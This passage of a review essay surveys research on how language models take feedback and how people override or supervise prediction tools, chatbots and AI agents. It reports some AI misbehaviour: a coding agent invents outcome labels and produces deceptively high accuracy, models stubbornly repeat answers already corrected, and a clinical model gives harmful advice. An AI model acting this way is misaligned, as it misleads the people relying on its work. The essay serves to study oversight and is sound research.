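In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about how well models use feedback. A solver model attempted a problem. If it was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini compared the attempt with the correct answer, and with a full solution where one existed, and explained the mistake. Software masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. The solver then tried again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in view, for up to ten rounds.

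Accuracy rose quickly in the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers estimated what each solver would have scored if it had used all the feedback it received. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best solvers finished 15 to 25 percentage points below that estimate, though AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points.

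Detailed feedback still helped much more than saying only that an answer was wrong. With detailed feedback, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached 73 percent on AIME and 97 percent on GPQA, compared with about 47 and 86 percent without the detail. High GPQA scores are easier to reach over repeated attempts because each question has four options, so a solver that tried a new option each time would be right by the fourth attempt. Even so, the models often repeated a choice they had already been told was wrong.

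To find out why errors persisted, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify those that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, still made after ten rounds. Depending on the test, o4-mini attributed 63 to 100 percent of these errors to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96 percent of its classifications in a sample.

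Jiang and colleagues then looked for a cause. Solvers that were more confident in their first answer were no less likely to improve. Answers about well-known subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, were no harder to correct than answers about obscure ones. The number of reasoning steps a problem required made little difference, and different models kept failing on different questions. Generating 25 answers and discarding any the solver had already tried raised accuracy, but not to the target, and the researchers could not explain the remaining gap.

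The solvers were three Llama models and the two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all released between December 2024 and April 2025. Newer models may use feedback better, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still left many hard problems unsolved after several rounds of guidance when Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*. GPT-5 did consistently better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on a mathematics test where the two had started with almost the same score.

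### How much of the gain comes from trying again

A model that gets ten attempts will solve more problems than a model that gets one, even without useful feedback. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, separated this effect from the effect of feedback. They tested 13 open models, each as both a student solving problems and a teacher commenting on wrong attempts. The table shows how many percentage points students gained between their first and tenth attempts.

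| Task | Retrying without feedback | Student's own feedback | Best teacher's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Roughly half of the gain with the best teacher would have come from retrying alone. The real share may be a little higher, because the researchers picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results. The student accounted for 77 to 96 percent of the variation in gains, far more than the teacher. If this holds for human teachers, an expert could improve her results more by switching to a model that takes correction well than by wording her corrections better.

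However, the teacher's knowledge sometimes made a large difference. In the language puzzles, the student has to infer the rules of an unfamiliar language, and teachers struggled to work out the answer themselves. Giving teachers the answer raised students' accuracy after ten attempts from 20 to 46 percent, although some of this gain may have come from teachers accidentally revealing it. Having the answer helped much less in mathematics. Feedback seems most valuable when it uses information that neither model could have worked out, such as a patient's test results.

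More detailed feedback can help or hurt a model, depending on the prompt. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking solved more puzzles as feedback became more informative under two styles of prompt, but fewer under a third.

### Applying a fix and finding one

The optimistic and pessimistic results conflict less than they appear to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted an error in an otherwise sound answer, and their fullest feedback usually contained the missing fact, so the model only had to put it in the right place. Jiang and colleagues chose problems that the solver had failed and hid the final answer, so the solver had to correct its reasoning and then work out the answer. The pharmacist's correction resembles the first kind of feedback when she writes "500 milligrams, not 5,000", and the second when she writes "you have misjudged how fast the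 kidneys clear this drug".

Both studies found that detailed feedback worked better than only telling the model it was wrong, but neither found that models used all of the detail. Even when given the correction, Qwen3-8B left about one in five planted errors unfixed. Jiang, Klissarov and Cupiał stopped giving feedback as soon as the answer was right, so their studies, too, can't show how many right answers a mistaken teacher would turn into wrong ones.

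### Evidence and opinion

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four small open models passages that supported the right answers to questions they had got wrong. Each passage was presented either as a reference note or as the user's own claim, after the words "I think". On average, the models corrected between 54 and 64 percent of their wrong answers when given the passages as reference notes, and between 40 and 56 percent when given the same passages as the user's claims. The gap was widest on fact-checking questions, where Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 81 to 46 percent.

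Giving less weight to "I think" is partly reasonable, since the phrase signals doubt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that changing an answer is warranted if the support available at the time was good enough, even if the new answer turns out to be wrong. By that standard, a model should change its answer more readily in response to a quoted handbook than to a user's belief.

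Ma and colleagues also found that training a model to resist unsupported pressure can make it resist good evidence. After such training, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned right answers on the fact-checking questions 33 percentage points less often, but it also accepted sound corrections from a reference note 54 points less often. Training for both goals at once reduced this conflict but did not remove it. Lee's steering experiment had a similar side effect on self-correction. Both studies used small models.

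### Teams of models with a known expert

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models defer to a teammate who knows more. In one task, four models ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One of them had received NASA's expert reasoning about the items. The models held four rounds of discussion and then chose an answer by majority vote.

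On the Moon task, teams of models that were told which member was the expert still produced rankings with 82 percent more error than the expert's own. On a similar task about a shipwreck, they had 59 percent more error. Telling the teams who the expert was made no clear difference on either task. The other models often proposed a position halfway between their view and the expert's, and teams that compromised more on the Moon task did worse. Compromising also limited the damage when one member tried to sabotage the team.

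These tasks used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. With stronger models, including GPT-5, teams of models that had information identifying the expert on each question beat the best single model on four of five standard tests. They still scored lower than they would have by following a member with the right answer whenever there was one.

This is only indirect evidence about human experts. The expert was a language model with extra text, and three other models could outvote it. A pharmacist talks to one model, which developers have trained to respond to users, and she can override its answer if it doesn't change. The result does suggest checking whether the model has fully accepted her correction or has only compromised on a figure between 5,000 milligrams and 500.

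### What to write, and how long it lasts

The evidence favours stating the fix, if the user knows it, and adding a source that supports it. A user who knows only where the problem lies should still say so, since models can often repair errors they could not find, according to earlier research cited in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026). The paper also suggests that models may rely too heavily on mistakes made earlier in a conversation. If a model repeats an error after two corrections, starting a new conversation with the right facts may work better than correcting it again, though none of these studies tested that with human experts. *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports that few users write such detailed feedback.

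A correction in a conversation affects later replies only while it remains in the text the model reads. It doesn't change the model itself, so the next pharmacist to ask may get the same wrong dose. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes how developers can make feedback last by training a model on the question, a criticism of the first answer and the revised answer. A model trained this way may learn to follow any criticism, even when it is wrong. In *LANPO* (2025), models that received feedback on the same problems they were training on scored much higher in training but no better on new problems, because the feedback gave away the answers.

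Training can improve a model's general ability to use corrections. Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations in which a teacher guided it towards solutions to mathematics problems. With feedback, it then did almost as well as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard mathematics test, and the improvement carried over to programming and puzzles. Written comments may also be enough to train automated scorers. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a scoring model learned as much from an expert grader's comments alone as from comments and numerical scores together.

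Only some corrections should last. If the standard dose was wrong, a model that learned the right one would help other users. But the patient's kidney failure should change the answer only for that patient, so the pharmacist will have to supply such facts each time, however well the model learns from its mistakes.

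## Overrides of prediction tools in courts, welfare offices and firms

Courts, welfare offices and companies used statistical prediction tools long before chatbots. These tools turn a defendant's history or a product's past sales into a score or forecast, and a professional decides whether to follow it. Records of those decisions cover real defendants, families and job applicants, and often include what happened next.

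These tools were much simpler than today's language models. A judge who thinks a risk score is too high can ignore it, but can't change it by arguing. Language models do change their answers in response to argument. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that, in simulations based on 61 published hospital cases, models moved towards a clinician's reasoning, including when it was misleading. The older records of overrides can therefore show how well professionals judge when to overrule a tool, but not what happens when they try to correct one.

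### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants before trial, and 12 of the 80 miss a court date or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 15 percent. An algorithm would also have released 80 people, 70 of whom the judge released. Eight of those 70 missed a court date or were arrested again. The judge detained the other 10, so nobody knows what they would have done if released.

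The algorithm's misconduct rate would have been 10 percent if all 10 would have behaved well, and 22.5 percent if all 10 would have got into trouble. The judge's overrides did harm in the first case and a lot of good in the second, but the court's records look the same in both.

Employers and welfare offices also lack some outcomes. A firm never learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, and a welfare office may never learn what happened to a child whose family it did not visit. Researchers can't simply use the outcomes they do have, because professionals chose whom to release, hire or investigate, often for reasons related to the outcome.

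### Changes to sales forecasts

Sales forecasts mostly avoid this problem. A company finds out how much customers wanted to buy whichever forecast it used, unless the forecast was so low that the product ran out. Researchers can therefore score both the software's forecast and the one staff replaced it with.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) did this for 66,068 forecasts at a drug company, a food company, a maker of household products and a retailer. The software extrapolated from each product's past sales. Staff then reviewed its forecasts, usually in a meeting, and could change them to allow for events such as promotions. They changed between 61 and 92 percent of forecasts at the three manufacturers, but 8 to 14 percent at the retailer. The table gives the error as a percentage of actual sales for the forecasts that staff changed.

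| Change | Number | Mean error, software | Mean error, staff | Median error, software | Median error, staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering a forecast improved accuracy on every measure. When manufacturers raised one, the median error fell but the mean error rose, which suggests that a minority of very large errors outweighed many modest improvements.

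Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found that the retailer's staff often raised their forecasts to a level that demand would rarely exceed, so that the shops would not run out. Comparing these figures with actual sales made the staff's results look very poor, which was unfair to them. However, the staff had never defined what their "forecasts" meant, and colleagues could easily have taken them for expected sales.

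Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism among the manufacturers' staff, who moved the forecast in the wrong direction in 34 percent of upward changes and 28 percent of downward ones. When the direction was right, upward changes overshot more often than downward ones. Measuring errors as a percentage of actual sales exaggerates the contrast between upward and downward changes, because a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100 percent, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. The figures on wrong direction don't depend on this measure.

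Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the manufacturers had banned upward changes, the remaining changes would have cut the mean error by over 20 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for all changes together. The 20-point figure covers only the forecasts that would still have been changed. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts that the manufacturers' staff changed, a ban would have cut the error by about 9 points, still more than twice the actual gain.

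The manufacturers' larger changes went in the right direction more often than their smaller ones. Fildes and colleagues split the changes at the median size. Among the larger changes, 74 percent of the upward ones and 79 percent of the downward ones went in the right direction, compared with 55 and 63 percent among the smaller changes.

Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make large changes only when they have a good reason, because senior managers may notice if a large change goes wrong. Many small changes seemed intended to show that staff were doing their job. Staff also found explanations for movements in sales that were probably random. This account is plausible, but none of the companies kept effective records of why staff had made each change, so the size of a change is only an indirect measure of how good the reason was.

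### A fault in a child-welfare tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that a child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. A fault caused the tool to read some inputs as zero, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault much like a trial with planted errors, except that the families were real and the staff did not know about the errors.

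The researchers compared the score staff saw with the score the tool should have displayed. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 percent of the others.

Staff also resisted some scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate calls with the highest scores. They investigated 66 percent of all such calls, but only 57 percent of those scored that high by mistake. They showed no such clear tendency to discount scores that were too high but fell below this range.

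De-Arteaga and colleagues dealt with unseen outcomes in two ways. They calculated the correct score for every call, including those that nobody investigated, and checked whether staff had moved towards it. For the families that the county investigated, they also checked whether a social worker had decided to provide services. Among the investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers decided to provide services for more than half of the families whose scores were too low and 15 percent of the others. Staff had evidently found families who needed help, although nobody can tell from the records how many such families they left out.

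The correct score is only what the tool would have displayed if it had worked properly. The study therefore shows that people can compensate for a faulty tool, but it doesn't show that they can outperform one that works. Staff may not have noticed the fault. When the correct score was high enough to trigger the approval rule, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw. This would happen if they relied mainly on the call and the family's records, which still contained the facts that the tool had lost.

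De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to those records was essential. They also note that the staff had learned to do the job before the tool existed. New employees who had always worked with a score might rely on it more.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that gave a new test to applicants for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test, an online questionnaire, rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the best. Managers also had interviews and résumés, and could hire whomever they liked.

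The measure of success was how long workers stayed, because half of those who left did so within 99 days and the firms paid for weeks of training. The test provided useful information, since new workers stayed just over 25 percent longer after the firms introduced it.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant the test rated higher was not hired. They compared 445 managers by the share of possible exceptions each had made. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6 percent less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew better, those who did so more often should have hired people who stayed longer.

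This comparison does not directly measure how applicants whom a manager turned down would have done, so Hoffman and colleagues looked at people whom a manager had passed over one month but hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though the difference could be due to chance. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer and passed-over yellows about 12 percent longer. The method covers only people who were eventually hired, who may differ from those who never were.

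The firms' data also did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow because every green had declined would appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues found similar results when they considered only groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where this was less likely to happen.

At the six firms that recorded output per hour, workers hired by managers who made more exceptions were no more productive, although the estimates are imprecise. So there is no clear sign that these managers accepted shorter stays in return for better work. The results are averages, so some exceptions may have been wise. But the managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, and may have had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

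### Bail judges and the few who beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 judges in a large US city who decided 37,855 bail cases between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest. They received risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, along with details that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness or a court officer's warning that the defendant was dangerous. The judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

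Angelova and colleagues used the court's rotating shifts to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Defendants were assigned to judges largely by chance, so all the judges saw similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show how that whole group behaves when free. The researchers compared release and misconduct rates across judges, then extended the trend to a judge who would release everyone in the group.

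Repeating this for different risk scores gave an estimate of the algorithm's misconduct rate at any level of leniency. The researchers could then compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so a judge would not look worse just for preferring to release more people.

Without this method, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on whether they assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant. With it, they estimated the share at 90 percent. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

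An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had chosen the same number of defendants at random, though the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, at roughly 41 to 97 percent. Angelova and colleagues also point out that 15.9 percent of released defendants committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everyone had been released. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, at 14.7 cases per 100 defendants instead of about 13, because the judges released only 83 percent of them.

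The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck doesn't seem to explain this, since judges' results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second half. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show exactly who belongs to the 10 percent. To find out what set them apart, the researchers compared the judges who had very probably done worse than the algorithm with all the others, so the others may include some judges who did not beat it.

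The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal histories. Years of experience made no detectable difference, although former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group. The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have:

- Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a particularly good predictor of misconduct. They gave less weight to the court officers' warnings, which did predict it.
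- After a hearing in which an unrelated defendant faced a charge for a serious violent crime committed while on release, weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate barely changed.
- In a survey about setting money bail, weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

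Stronger judges also ordered supervision 12.8 points more often and drug or alcohol conditions 9.3 points more often. Such conditions may prevent misconduct, in which case part of these judges' advantage came from the conditions they set rather than from knowing better whom to release.

### What sets helpful overrides apart

Private knowledge is not enough to make an override helpful. The hiring managers had interviewed the applicants, and both groups of judges had information that the algorithm lacked. The stronger judges did better because they relied on facts that predicted misconduct and ignored those that did not. As in the laboratory experiments on private knowledge, people had to know when to use their extra information and how much weight to give it.

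Correcting the tool was unusually easy in the child-welfare office. The tool was missing facts about a family's history that it would normally have counted, so anyone who read the file would tend to adjust in the right direction. The sales staff had a harder job because, although they might know that a promotion was coming, they had to estimate how much it would raise sales, and they often guessed too high.

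The sales forecasts support the idea that people have better reasons for large overrides, but the hiring test does not. Choosing a red over a green departs further from the test than choosing a yellow over a green, and it appears to have turned out worse. The bail decisions don't support the idea either, since stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar points on the risk scale. A large override may reflect strong evidence or strong prejudice. Evidence is probably more likely to be the reason in a sales office, where the result arrives within weeks and colleagues can see who was wrong.

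None of the four studies matched the reason for each override with the override's outcome, so the evidence that specific reasons help is indirect. Fildes and Goodwin recommend that companies record a reason for every change. A company that did so could learn which of its staff's reasons to trust.

People also follow or overrule a tool for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation changed the consequences of the decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone against advice may expect more blame if the release goes wrong.

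Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Pressure to justify overrides can therefore reduce them without improving decisions.

### Language-model advice in live care

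Comparable records for language models are only beginning to appear. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) covers four and a half months in which clinicians used a language model built into a health-record system and gave feedback on its answers. Knowing the context, such as a clinician's role and specialty, made it substantially easier to predict whether the clinician would accept an answer.

A clinician may reject a model's correct answer because it doesn't help with her patient, or accept a wrong one because it sounds familiar. A hospital can therefore use these decisions to judge whether its staff find the model useful, but not whether they are catching its mistakes.

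In a study in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a language model gave actively harmful advice in 7.8 percent of patient encounters. Nearly half of this advice concerned unsuitable medication, and about a third left out a critical diagnosis. Clinicians followed the harmful advice fully or partly in 59 percent of those encounters, or about 46 of every 1,000 encounters overall. Follow-up reviews confirmed no resulting harm to patients.

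The study also found that the model's guidance matched local guidelines in 99 percent of cases. This is hard to reconcile with harmful advice in 7.8 percent of encounters, unless some advice followed the guidelines and was still harmful, or the two measures covered different things. A clinic that checked only whether advice matched the guidelines might have missed most of the harmful advice.

Judging the advice itself partly avoids the problem of unseen outcomes, much as the recalculated scores did in Allegheny County. A reviewer can decide that a drug was wrong for a patient whether or not the clinician prescribed it.

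But the figures cover only harmful advice, and a full assessment also needs to count the sound advice that clinicians rejected. If clinicians did the right thing every time they ignored harmful advice, they corrected 41 percent of it. Harmful advice appeared in 7.8 percent of encounters, so if every mistake counts equally, overrides improved care only if clinicians wrongly rejected less than about 3.5 percent of the sound advice. In the dermatology study, which used exam questions, the doctors' harmful change rate was 10 percent.

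## Records of people working with chatbots and AI agents

Companies that run chatbots can see how often people question an answer when no researcher has prompted them to. Their records cover many more people than any experiment, but they almost never include the right answer, so researchers can rarely use them to calculate a correction rate or a harmful change rate. Smaller studies provide some of the missing detail by recording everything a few people do.

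### How often people question an answer

Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, looked for signs of skilled use in 9,830 conversations and called the result the AI Fluency Index. The conversations came from one week in January 2026 (a footnote gives the year as 2025), and all had several exchanges. Claude Sonnet 4 recorded whether each conversation showed each of 11 behaviours, such as checking facts, pointing out missing context and asking Claude to explain its reasoning. The other 13 behaviours on Anthropic's full list of 24, such as being honest with others about using AI, happen outside the conversation.

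In 86 percent of the conversations, the user built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. Anthropic calls this iteration. Users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in these conversations as in the rest, and 4 times as likely to point out missing context.

This is weak evidence that iterating makes people more critical. A user who questions an answer hasn't simply accepted it, so the questioning alone may make the conversation count as iteration. Longer conversations also give every behaviour more chances to appear. Anthropic acknowledges that the link is only a correlation and that something else, such as task complexity, could explain both.

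About 12 percent of the conversations produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. The table shows how much more or less common some behaviours were in these conversations than in the others.

| Behaviour | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
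| Iterating | +9.7 |
| Questioning the reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 |

People who were making something gave more instructions and went back and forth more, but they questioned the result less. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look finished, so people see no need to check it. Accuracy may also matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing the look of an app. Or people may have checked the work outside the conversation, where the check wouldn't be recorded. For example, a programmer can run the code, and a pharmacist can look up a dose in a handbook.

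The index also doesn't measure whether users were right to question an answer. A pharmacist who challenged a correct dose would score the same as one who caught a tenfold error. The sample covers only one company's chatbot, and Anthropic thinks the users sampled were probably early adopters who were already comfortable with AI.

### Experience with the tool and knowledge of the field

An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, as well as answer questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks users to approve each action unless they turn on automatic approval. Users can also interrupt it while it works.

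Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40 percent. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does after a user's message until it next stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but step in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step.

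The Decoder read the same figures less favourably and reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate is nearly double that of new users, but they still let more than nine turns in ten run without interruption. The rate also misses much of the supervision that new users do, because someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start, so the figures don't prove that experience changed users' habits.

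Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3 percent of turns. That figure excludes corrections they type after the agent has stopped.

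People may intervene less often because an agent makes fewer mistakes, rather than because they are paying less attention. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Across the products that other companies have built on Claude, however, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67 percent on the most complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise the model least closely on the tasks where it is most likely to go wrong.

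An agent can also ask for information. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. This could help users share private knowledge, because a user who is asked about a patient's kidneys doesn't have to realise that the system lacks that information. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

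Someone can be experienced with Claude Code and still know little about the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, in which Claude rated how much users seemed to know about the particular task. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never programmed in Python could count as an expert if she told Claude exactly which accounting rules a program must follow and noticed a case that the program handled wrongly.

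The table compares sessions of the same kind, from the same month and with the same estimated value, whose users had similar jobs and worked on similar subjects. Verified success requires evidence such as a passed test. A session hit trouble if, for example, a test failed or the user expressed dissatisfaction.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
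| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the difference was between novices and intermediates. A working knowledge of the field seems to bring much of the benefit, and deep expertise adds a little more. The user's profession mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else.

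However, these results are partly circular, because one sign Claude used to rate expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Someone who fixed the agent's mistake would therefore look more expert and also be more likely to finish the task. A user's explicit approval could also count as evidence of success, so if someone accepted a faulty program and thanked Claude for it, the session might look successful because of overreliance.

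### Which mistakes experts catch

To find out what an expert adds, researchers need to follow individual mistakes from start to finish. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, using a complete record of one scientist working with a team of AI agents. The scientist and agents used an X-ray beam at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York to study how tiny particles pack together in thin films. A lead agent passed the scientist's instructions to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the measurements, chose where to measure next and produced charts. All the agents used Claude Opus 4.8. The work took more than 50 hours over three sessions.

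Luthra and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 search the messages for corrections, meaning messages that showed an earlier claim or action was wrong. For each correction, the model traced who had introduced the error, who first caught it and who reported fixing it. It checked each link three times with differently worded instructions, and the researchers counted a link only if at least two checks agreed. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, later confirmed 84 and 79 percent, respectively, of the 392 reconstructed histories in full. A human annotator confirmed 18 of a sample of 21.

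The table adds up the counts from the three sessions.

| Who introduced the error | Errors | Caught by scientist | Caught by lead agent | Caught by specialist agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 2 | 14 | 5 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 27 | 88 | 75 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 26 | 66 | 53 |
| No message identified | 36 | 2 | 8 | 26 |

The scientist caught 53 (16 percent) of the 335 errors attributed to agents. The agents caught the rest, often by correcting themselves or one another. The scientist wrote 17 percent of the messages but less than 1 percent of the text, so catching these errors took few words.

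The scientist had to use scientific judgement or look at the results to catch many of the errors. For example, the scientist wanted the instrument to be able to take measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart. The lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct, but the scientist saw on a chart that the measurements still fell on a 0.05-millimetre grid. A specialist agent then found and fixed the fault in the program. The scientist also noticed that the agents were drifting towards the wrong type of particle packing, and that they had calculated orientations from data with no valid signal.

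In these cases the scientist noticed that a result looked wrong, and the agents found the cause in the code or the logs. The scientist reported only one fix across the three sessions. So an expert can make a useful correction without knowing how to repair the fault, as experiments on feedback also suggest.

The scientist sometimes noticed something the agents had missed, such as an extra peak in one measurement. The lead agent asked the agent in charge of analysis to investigate the peak. That agent's first program failed to detect it, so the agent looked at a chart, found roughly where the peak was and wrote a better program. The team later used the peak to decide where to measure.

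The agents also caught 19 of the scientist's 21 recorded errors. These included naming the wrong data folder, giving a value off by a factor of ten and saying no data had been collected when files already existed. The agents didn't automatically accept what the scientist said in these cases, perhaps because they could check many of the claims against files or calibration data. If a pharmacist told a chatbot about a patient's kidneys, the chatbot would usually have nothing to check her claim against.

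A record like this shows which kinds of mistakes an expert can catch and how they get corrected, but one scientist working with one agent system can't show how often experts catch mistakes in general. The scientist made 20 percent of all catches in the first session, 9 percent in the second and 18 percent in the third. Luthra and colleagues think the share may have dropped in the second session because the lead agent could keep less text in view, and the specialists corrected many of its statements about their own work. The expert's contribution may therefore depend as much on the system as on the expert.

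The record also contains only errors that someone caught. If the team missed another 300 errors, the scientist's correction rate would be far below 16 percent. To count missed errors, researchers need a task with a flaw they already know about.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company. Participants each had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a firm, with help from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

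The data didn't record who had left, as stated in the instructions. If a user simply handed over the task, the agent tended to invent a rule for who counted as a leaver and then predict those labels from the same data it had used to create them. For example, it might label people who worked long hours as leavers and then use their hours to predict who would leave. Data scientists call this label leakage. The accuracy would look excellent, often above 90 percent, but only because the predictions reproduced the agent's invented rule.

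Fifteen participants built a model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. None of the 11 people who submitted them noticed it, although four had above-average expertise for the group. Only two participants recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists. Asking the agent to review its own work didn't help either of the two people who tried it and finished the task.

High accuracy is usually a good sign, which may be why so many experts missed the flaw. The X-ray scientist could see on a chart that the measurements were in the wrong places, but people in this task had to ask how the labels had been made or become suspicious of such a good result.

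Participants had similar difficulty when they reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. About 70 percent noticed that it wrongly excluded people who had not adopted a software tool, an exclusion the text stated openly. Nobody noticed that the analysis discussed what a negative relationship would mean when the numbers showed almost no relationship. To catch that error, they had to compare the written claim with the result.

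### What people report and what they do

Ma and colleagues also compared how people said they use AI with what they did. Before the task, participants rated their usual involvement on a five-point scale, from leaving everything to the agent to staying fully in control. Two researchers later rated recordings of each session on the same scale.

| | Novices (12 people) | Experts (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
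| Claimed more involvement than observed | 7 | 3 |
| Claimed less involvement than observed | 0 | 5 |
| Average difference (points on the scale) | +1.08 | −0.12 |

Novices overestimated their involvement by about one point, while experts' estimates were close on average. After the task, 16 of the 20 gave the same rating as before.

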